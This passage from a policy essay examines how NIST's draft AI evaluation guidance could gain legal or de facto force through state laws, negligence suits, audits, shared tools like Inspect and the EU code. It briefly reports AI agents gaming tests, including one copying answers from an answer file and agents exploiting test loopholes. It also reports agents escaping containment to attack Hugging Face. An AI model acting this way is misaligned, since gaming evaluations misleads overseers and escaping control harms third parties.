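SB 53 can make the guidance binding in another way, because it requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a developer writes that it will follow NIST AI 800-2 in all its cyber tests and then doesn't, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. For now, this is probably the most direct way for CAISI's guidance to gain legal force. But developers choose whether to make this promise, and a cautious lawyer would suggest weaker wording, such as "we consult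 NIST guidance where appropriate", which is almost impossible to violate.

SB 53 uses federal guidance more explicitly for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then comply by meeting the federal standards. This provision doesn't cover evaluations, but a legislature could write a similar one that does.

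New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

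An auditor needs a standard to test against, and the obvious one is the developer's own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework only to "evaluate each new model for cyber risk before release". If it ran one benchmark, once, with a small token budget, the auditor would have to conclude that it kept its promise. If the framework instead committed the developer to following NIST AI 800-2, the auditor could ask how it chose the budget, whether anyone tuned the prompts on the final test questions, and why the report gives no uncertainty interval.

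Even then, the auditor would have trouble with CAISI's wording. CAISI advises evaluators to "consider" reporting results question by question, and a developer can satisfy that with a memo saying it considered this and decided against it. To audit against the guidance, somebody would have to rewrite the advice as statements that are either true or false, such as "the report gives the number of attempts at each question". CAISI could do this in an appendix to the final version and keep the guidance voluntary. Otherwise audit firms will write their own checklists, and the developers who pay them will have some influence over how demanding those are.

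The federal government could also block the state route. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Justice Department has already intervened in a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. If Congress overrode the Illinois law before 2028, the audits it requires might never begin.

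### What a court could do with guidance

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable person or company would have in its position. Breaking a safety statute can be nearly enough to prove negligence. Ignoring voluntary guidance is weaker evidence, but lawyers can use the guidance to show what careful companies knew and did.

Suppose the chemistry company's supplies agent orders two chemicals that react with each other, and a warehouse worker is hurt in the fire that follows. The worker's lawyer shows that the company tested the agent once on each kind of order and never read a transcript, although CAISI had publicly recommended transcript review. The company replies that CAISI called its practices preliminary and that hardly any other buyer followed them. The court could rule either way, but the company now has to justify how it tested the agent,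 which it might never have had to do without CAISI's guidance.

An AI developer can't win a negligence suit just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. A developer whose tests were no worse than anyone else's could lose for the same reason, especially if a government agency had published an inexpensive way to improve them.

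Guidance can help defendants too. A developer that followed every relevant practice and kept records has good evidence that it was careful, even if its model later caused harm. This may be a strong incentive to follow the guidance. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball reports. Following a published guide and keeping records is a fairly inexpensive way to protect against such claims.

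California's pending suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, alleges that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). A court could decide that question without considering any CAISI document, but the guidance might be useful evidence of what was foreseeable.

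NIST, the NSA and CISA published their practices for containing agents in October, so California can't fault OpenAI for ignoring them in July. The state could rely more on Hamin and Edelman's post on cheating, which CAISI had published the previous December. In it, a government agency publicly warned that agents exploit loopholes in their tests and advised how to close them. OpenAI could answer that looking up the answer to a hacking puzzle is very different from a joint attack by hundreds of agents on another company, and that nobody at CAISI had predicted such an attack. Both points have some merit.

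A developer whose agents escape in the same way in 2027 will be in a worse position, because if it ignored the October practices, it could hardly argue that nobody had thought of such precautions.

OpenAI also faces a class action over the same attack. Duball says the suit relies on California's law against computer fraud. Evaluation guidance may matter less in that case, because such laws mainly cover unauthorised access rather than how carefully someone ran a test. Either case could also settle, which would leave other developers with no ruling on what reasonable care requires.

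### How the Cybersecurity Framework became expected

One of NIST's voluntary documents has gained force before. In February 2013, President Obama ordered NIST to develop a framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. A year later, NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework, which groups security work under broad functions, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them. Companies were not required to use it.

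About two years after NIST published its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, the research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of US organisations were using it. In May 2017, President Trump signed Executive Order 13800, which required every federal agency to use it. In 2018, Ohio gave businesses a legal defence against data breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, and the statute lists NIST's by name.

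Within five years, the framework had gone from a suggestion to a requirement for federal agencies and a legal advantage for companies in Ohio, and NIST hadn't needed any new powers. Ohio's approach is especially relevant to AI evaluation because a company that ignores the framework breaks no rule and only gives up a legal defence. A state could offer AI developers the same defence for following CAISI's guidance, though the guidance would have to be final before a law could name it.

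In other respects, NIST AI 800-2 faces a harder path to adoption than the first Cybersecurity Framework did. NIST finished the framework within a year of the president's order, whereas CAISI's draft has no comparable order behind it and was still not final ten months after its release. Companies also had a self-interested reason to adopt the framework, because they suffer when someone breaks into their systems. A developer that tests its model badly may not suffer, and may even gain if a weak test makes a dangerous model look safe or a careless test makes a mediocre model look good.

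NIST is also preparing a version of its Cybersecurity Framework for AI, according to its March slides. Companies already use the original framework, so the AI version could reach them faster than NIST AI 800-2. But it is mainly about securing AI systems and defending against AI-enabled attacks, and much less about measuring what a model can do.

### Whether guidance should stay voluntary

Benchmarks go out of date so quickly that a detailed law on evaluation would be risky. If Congress had required every developer to report its score on SWE-bench Verified when the benchmark came out in 2024, developers would still have been reporting it in 2026, when it was no longer useful. House Speaker Mike Johnson makes a similar point about legislation in general. Duball reports him saying that the proposals in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete", partly by advances in the technology.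 Johnson was also explaining why Congress had failed to act, so his view deserves some scepticism.

In principle, CAISI can revise guidance faster than a legislature can amend a law. CAISI, the NSA and CISA published advice on containing agents about three months after the July incidents, while the Illinois audits won't start until well over a year after the governor signed the law. But voluntary guidance isn't always quick, and NIST AI 800-2 has progressed slowly.

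Supporters also value cooperation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. CAISI has benefited from this approach, since developers lend it unreleased models with the safeguards removed. Developers might be more guarded with an agency that could fine them for what it found. Still, bank examiners have legal powers and see a great deal of confidential information, so a regulator can get access without relying on goodwill.

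The main weakness of voluntary guidance is that companies can follow only the parts that suit them. A developer might adopt CAISI's advice on confidence intervals, which costs almost nothing, but ignore its advice on reading transcripts, which is more expensive and may reveal something embarrassing. The developer would face no penalty. It could truthfully tell customers that its evaluations draw on NIST guidance, and few of them would know what it had left out.

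Voluntary guidance also depends on who is in power. CAISI has had three names in three years, and it renegotiated its first testing agreements to fit a new administration's priorities. The AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, another voluntary document. A future president could order equally political changes to the evaluation guidance, or could close CAISI. Developers and auditors have less reason to build their procedures around guidance that may not last beyond the next election.

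A legislature could get most of the benefits of both approaches by making disclosure compulsory and leaving the methods voluntary. Developers would have to report which of NIST's current practices they followed in each major evaluation and explain any they skipped, with penalties for false statements. CAISI could then keep revising the technical advice, and a company with a better method could use it and explain why. This would give whoever controls NIST some influence over state law, so a cautious state might refer to a specific edition of the guidance and decide for itself when to adopt a newer one.

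## Shared tools and competing standards

No law requires English-language keyboards to start with the letters QWERTY, but a manufacturer that sold a different layout would have to explain why. QWERTY is a de facto standard, a practice that most of a field follows and expects although no law requires it. If CAISI's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, were becoming one for AI evaluation, we would expect to see five signs:

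- Other evaluators cite the draft when they describe their methods.
- Popular software builds in its practices, so that people follow them by default.
- Published reports use its format.
- Buyers and auditors ask for evaluations that follow it.
- Evaluators who depart from it explain why.

Citations are the weakest sign, because an evaluator can cite the draft and ignore most of it. The strongest is probably an evaluator explaining why it departed from the draft, since people rarely explain a choice unless their readers expected a different one. Buyers and auditors have hardly begun to demand use of the draft. Neither CAISI's purchasing agreement with the General Services Administration nor California's safety law mentions it.

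A practice can spread without doing any good. According to GovCIO's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, NIST has proposed judging whether AI standards work by using a "theory of change", an account of how a standard is supposed to achieve its goal that can be compared with what happened. For NIST AI 800-2, one could have ten teams evaluate the same model, ask five of them to follow the draft, and check whether those five teams' scores are more similar to each other than the other five teams' scores are.

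### Who cites the draft

The clearest sign of the draft's influence is the July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network singles out the draft among the publications it builds on and refers readers to the draft for more detail at least seven times, on subjects from choosing benchmarks to writing code.

The Network adopted three of CAISI's four principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity and cost control. It gave the fourth, performance optimisation, its own section and renamed it capability elicitation. The new name is slightly better because "optimisation" suggests pushing a score as high as possible, and the Network points out that evaluators don't always want to find a model's upper limit. The Network also adds the most to the draft in this section, which gives third-party evaluators more specific advice,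 including the three-way split of test questions.

The Network's guidance omits much of CAISI's advice on analysis and reporting. The Network requests uncertainty estimates in a single sentence, among the common problems to look for when debugging.

The July guide also leaves out some of the Network's own conclusions. In February, the Network's members listed eight areas of agreement, which UK AISI published in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. One was that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well everywhere. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Swahili. The guide has no advice on testing for this.

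Member governments have helped spread the guidance. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the Network's guide on its website and links to it. Canada's ISED cites NIST AI 800-2 directly and describes its own reporting proposals as consistent with it.

These citations show that the draft is acceptable to governments that already work with CAISI, but much less about whether it is acceptable to evaluators in general. CAISI helped shape the consensus behind the Network's guide, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that one aim of CAISI's participation is to promote practices that "reflect American values".

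Citations in developers' system cards would be better evidence, because a company describing how it tested its own product has no diplomatic reason to mention CAISI. It is unclear how many system cards or third-party reports cite NIST AI 800-2 or its statistical companion, NIST AI 800-3. Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because a developer that keeps its tuning questions separate from its test questions may be following CAISI's recommendation or its own statisticians' long-standing practice.

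### Report formats and explained departures

Canada also points evaluators to a CAISI template for evaluation reports and expects such templates to become more common. If developers adopted CAISI's template, readers could find the token budget and the number of attempts in the same place in every report, and could see when a developer had left either blank.

The Network's members agreed in February that templates help, but they did not agree on how flexible templates should be. A template designed for multiple-choice exams would have no place to record an agent's network access. One that covered every kind of test would be mostly blank for a simple exam. ISED adds that overly rigid formats can encourage gaming or limit innovation. A short core template for every report, with extra pages for agents and for human studies, would avoid most of these problems.

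ISED's minimum is a reasonable start on that core. Evaluators would state what the test is for, how it works, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are, and any conflicts of interest. Conflicts of interest are easy to forget, but readers should know when a third-party evaluator depends on a developer for access or money, even if the evaluator is honest.

ISED calls for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. It adds that when two models' intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one model is better. The advice about overlap is sound for readers who have only the published scores, but not for an evaluator who can compare the models question by question.

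CAISI itself doesn't yet report uncertainty in a single format. The ± figures in its July table for GLM-5.2 match one standard error. Later that month, CAISI and UK AISI published an assessment of Kimi K3, but NIST describes the error bars in that report as 95% confidence intervals.

In that assessment, UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests, which they attributed to how Kimi K3 was hosted. CAISI has also suggested reasons why its SWE-bench scores are lower than other evaluators'. Both explanations concern differences from the institutes' own or other evaluators' usual practice, not from NIST AI 800-2. If the draft were becoming a standard, we would expect to see sentences such as "we ran each task once, not several times as NIST recommends, because each attempt cost $60."

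### How Inspect spreads practice through code

Using the same software can also lead evaluators to work in the same way. The most important example is Inspect, which UK AISI released in 2024. OECD's *Inspect* describes it as an open-source framework with components that people can reuse across evaluations.

Suppose the chemistry company writes its 200-question exam as an Inspect script, which contains the questions, the prompt and the scoring rule. To run the exam on an OpenAI model and then an Anthropic one without changing the script, it installs each developer's software package, enters its access keys and changes the model's name in the command, as UK AISI shows in its instructions. Inspect also records the settings and saves the transcripts automatically. If the company publishes its script, another laboratory can run the same exam without guessing the prompt from a description in a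 report.

Apollo Research is one of Inspect's best-documented users. It explains in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it had built its own framework and run tens of thousands of test samples on it, but switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating other people's work. It now builds all its new evaluations in Inspect. UK AISI quotes Apollo as saying that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". UK AISI also says that other government institutions use Inspect and that more than 240 people have contributed to its main code.

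Other organisations have built tools that work with Inspect. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists Hawk, METR's platform for running Inspect evaluations on cloud computers, and a Hugging Face tool for running them on Hugging Face's hardware. It also lists Petri, from Anthropic, and Docent, a Transluce program for searching and summarising transcripts. An organisation that writes an extension probably expects many other people to use Inspect, though it doesn't necessarily use Inspect for all its own tests.

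CAISI also uses Inspect, and ran its SWE-bench agents in Inspect's general-purpose scaffold. Two CAISI staff and six from UK AISI gave detailed feedback in September 2025 on Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made benchmarks, according to the project's funding pitch on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects. The project was asking for money, so it had a reason to mention its government users.

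Two evaluators who both use Inspect can still get different results, because they choose their own prompts, token budgets and number of attempts. They also share any mistakes in the software. If a ready-made chemistry benchmark marks "the third option" as wrong when the answer is C, every laboratory that uses it will get the same low score, and their agreement will make the score look correct. This is a realistic worry because, according to the funding pitch, people who create benchmarks have too little incentive to do time-consuming quality checks. Anyone can check and correct open-source code, but the mistakes remain until someone does.

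Inspect is good evidence that evaluators are converging on shared tools, but not that they are converging on CAISI's guidance. UK AISI released Inspect well before CAISI published its draft, so any overlap between the tool and the draft may come from good practices that both institutes already knew. The Network recommends both Inspect and Moonshot, a similar program from Singapore, but does not suggest that either implements NIST AI 800-2.

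CAISI could change this with fairly little effort by writing an Inspect extension. The extension could warn evaluators before they report a score without an interval, count the runs that used up their token budget, and fill in most of CAISI's report template automatically. A small team is far more likely to install a free program than to work through nine practices by hand.

### The EU's code of practice

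Several other documents could become the common standard instead of NIST AI 800-2, or alongside it.

| Document | What it is for | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Running and reporting automated benchmarks | Initial draft, January 2026 | No |
| The International Network's guide | Helping third-party evaluators run automated tests | Completed July 2026 | No |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Helping developers comply with the EU AI Act | Final version, July 2025 | The code is voluntary, but the Act is law |
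| NIST's "zero draft" on testing | A general framework for an international standard | Detailed outline, 2025 | No |
| NIST's TEVV-Athlon, NIST AI 200-2 | Designing an assessment around an organisation's needs | Initial draft, August 2026 | No |
| METR's example protocol | Evaluating AI agents | Published 2024 | No |

The EU code has the most legal weight. As the Network notes in its guide, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it reflects what happened in the test rather than a fault in the method. The supplies agent's 70% result lacked internal validity because the agent had copied some of its orders from an answer file. A result is reproducible if another team can repeat the test and get a similar result.

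Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Developers can show that they have done this by following the code, and those that don't sign must show it by other means. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

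The EU code and the US draft complement each other. The three requirements in the code's Appendix 3 describe what a good evaluation achieves, and CAISI's draft describes steps to achieve it. A developer could use CAISI's advice on debugging to support a claim of internal validity, its advice on protocol design for external validity, and its advice on sharing settings for reproducibility. The developer would still need other guidance for human studies and safeguard tests.

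European law might therefore give CAISI's guidance more force than any American law has so far, even though CAISI's jobs include opposing foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. The EU belongs to the Network, whose guide already recommends the draft, so a European official would find it awkward to call the same practices inadequate.

### International standards and NIST's other drafts

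The formal route to an international AI standard is through ISO and IEC, two standards organisations that work together on AI in a subcommittee, SC 42. NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes a plan for NIST to write a "zero draft", a preliminary text for others to develop, on the testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI. NIST would then submit the draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposed it and SC 42 accepted it, the draft would go through the usual consensus process, in which NIST would have no more influence than a typical contributor.

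An ISO/IEC standard would also be voluntary, but it could gain force more easily than CAISI's draft because California's law specifically mentions international standards and many companies are used to writing them into contracts.

The outline assigns each of the four words a meaning. In the chemistry company's case:

- Evaluation is any documented way of judging whether the model meets set criteria, including interviews with the staff who use it.
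- Testing is one method of evaluation that follows a strict, repeatable procedure, such as scoring the 200 exam questions.
- Verification checks the model against its specification. If the seller promised 75% on the exam, the score settles the matter.
- Validation checks whether the model meets the company's actual needs. For this, somebody has to know what goes on in the laboratory.

The International Network uses "evaluation" more narrowly, to mean a set of tasks given to a model, and acknowledges that others call this a benchmark. The difference could cause trouble in a contract if a seller who promised to "evaluate" a model thought one benchmark was enough, while the buyer expected interviews and a laboratory trial.

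NIST said it kept its planned standard general because the field was developing too quickly to standardise technical details, and that it would leave most methods to an appendix. This seems wise, since SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful in less than the roughly three years that an ISO standard commonly takes to complete. But a framework general enough to last can't specify how many tokens an evaluator should allow, so it wouldn't replace NIST AI 800-2.

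In August 2026, NIST released another draft on the same subject, which it announced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The draft describes a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design its own assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon. It consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on whatever the organisation wants to measure. The chemistry company might choose an exam, a set of old experiments to plan and a supervised week in the laboratory, and use them to see whether the model saves time without making the work less safe.

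A hospital that followed the same framework would choose different events, so nobody could compare its results with the chemistry company's. The framework is fine for an organisation that wants to know whether a system works for its own purposes, but much less useful to a government that wants to compare 20 models, where CAISI's principle of comparability is essential.

NIST also asked commenters on the TEVV-Athlon draft how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation, a year after proposing definitions in the outline. Asking again is sensible if people still disagree, but it suggests that even NIST's basic vocabulary isn't settled. A company that wants to evaluate a model now has several NIST documents to choose from. It could use the TEVV-Athlon to decide which tests to run and NIST AI 800-2 to run the automated ones. NIST would help readers a lot by publishing a single page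 that explained how the documents fit together.

### Standards set by shared tests and metrics

Evaluators can agree on a particular test without agreeing on general guidance. CAISI's partnership with Scale AI, which led to the DualChem benchmark, began in February 2025, nearly a year before the draft. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the company hoped DualChem would be a "blueprint" and that it could build similar tests in any field the government cares about.

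NIST also runs tests itself, through its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE). It plans to add natural language processing to the programme, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. AITE would then cover some of the same models as CAISI's guidance.

A shared test makes scores easier to compare than shared advice does, because every model answers the same questions. But each test covers a narrow subject, and outsiders can't run a test whose questions are secret. If agencies came to rely on DualChem, Scale would have a lot of influence over what counts as a dangerous chemistry model. Fenkell rightly says that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, but officials would still be working with Scale's questions.

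METR has probably had more influence through its time horizon measure than through its example protocol. UK AISI adopted the measure for cyber tasks, although no standards body had recommended it. People could understand "a task that takes a person two hours" without reading any guidance.

### Commenters who wanted a different standard

In a public comment on NIST AI 800-2, NFHA and 17 other groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Common Cause and UnidosUS, asked for stricter standards in fields such as housing, lending, employment and healthcare. Evaluators in these fields would use civil rights benchmarks, report results separately for each legally protected group, document how people oversee the system, and continue to monitor it after release. The groups also want CAISI to define discriminatory output as a worst-case behaviour that evaluators must assess wherever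 civil rights law applies.

Their reason is that, without a comprehensive federal AI law, NIST's advice may shape what developers build. They add that developers often optimise their models for whatever an evaluation framework measures. If the framework omits discrimination, a developer may improve the model on everything it does measure and leave discrimination unchanged.

A separate supplement for high-stakes fields would answer much of the objection that CAISI writes voluntary guidance for all kinds of language models and can't require anything. The general document would stay short, and a housing authority could require the supplement in its contracts. The bigger obstacle is political. The administration told NIST to remove references to diversity from another of its voluntary documents, so it seems unlikely to welcome a chapter on disparate impact. The groups may have more success if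 they write the supplement themselves and ask state agencies to adopt it.

NFHA used a language model to grade the answers in its housing test, and realised that the whole evaluation would break if the provider withdrew that model. It calls this risk endpoint volatility, and the finding would help evaluators in any field. If the chemistry company's grader were withdrawn in September and replaced by a stricter one, the chemistry model's score might drop from 75% to 71% even though the model hadn't changed. To guard against this, the company could keep a sample of answers graded by its own chemists and check each new grader against it.

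NFHA also asks NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds that a system is harmful or unfit for its purpose. This request is fair because an evaluator can follow all nine practices, find a serious problem and get no advice on whether to delay the release, restrict the system or warn its users.

The Box Commons told CAISI that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, legal compliance and insurance, and that the people who use them often aren't technical. It asked for the guidance to address certification and to treat behavioural safety as a separate subject. Insurers could become important because a company that ignores voluntary guidance may still care about a higher premium. But insurers need scores they can compare across many companies, which is nearly the opposite of what a customised assessment provides. Making reliability a separate objective, as the Princeton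 researchers requested, would also help insurers, since an agent that fails unpredictably is expensive to insure.

It may be hard to tell what effect these comments had, because NIST said it did not plan to publish the feedback. Outsiders can read only the comments that commenters released themselves. If the final version omits the civil rights groups' proposals, readers won't know whether CAISI thought they were outside its remit, disagreed with them, or received stronger objections from developers. CAISI could answer most of these questions by publishing a short summary of the main requests and its reasons for accepting or rejecting each.
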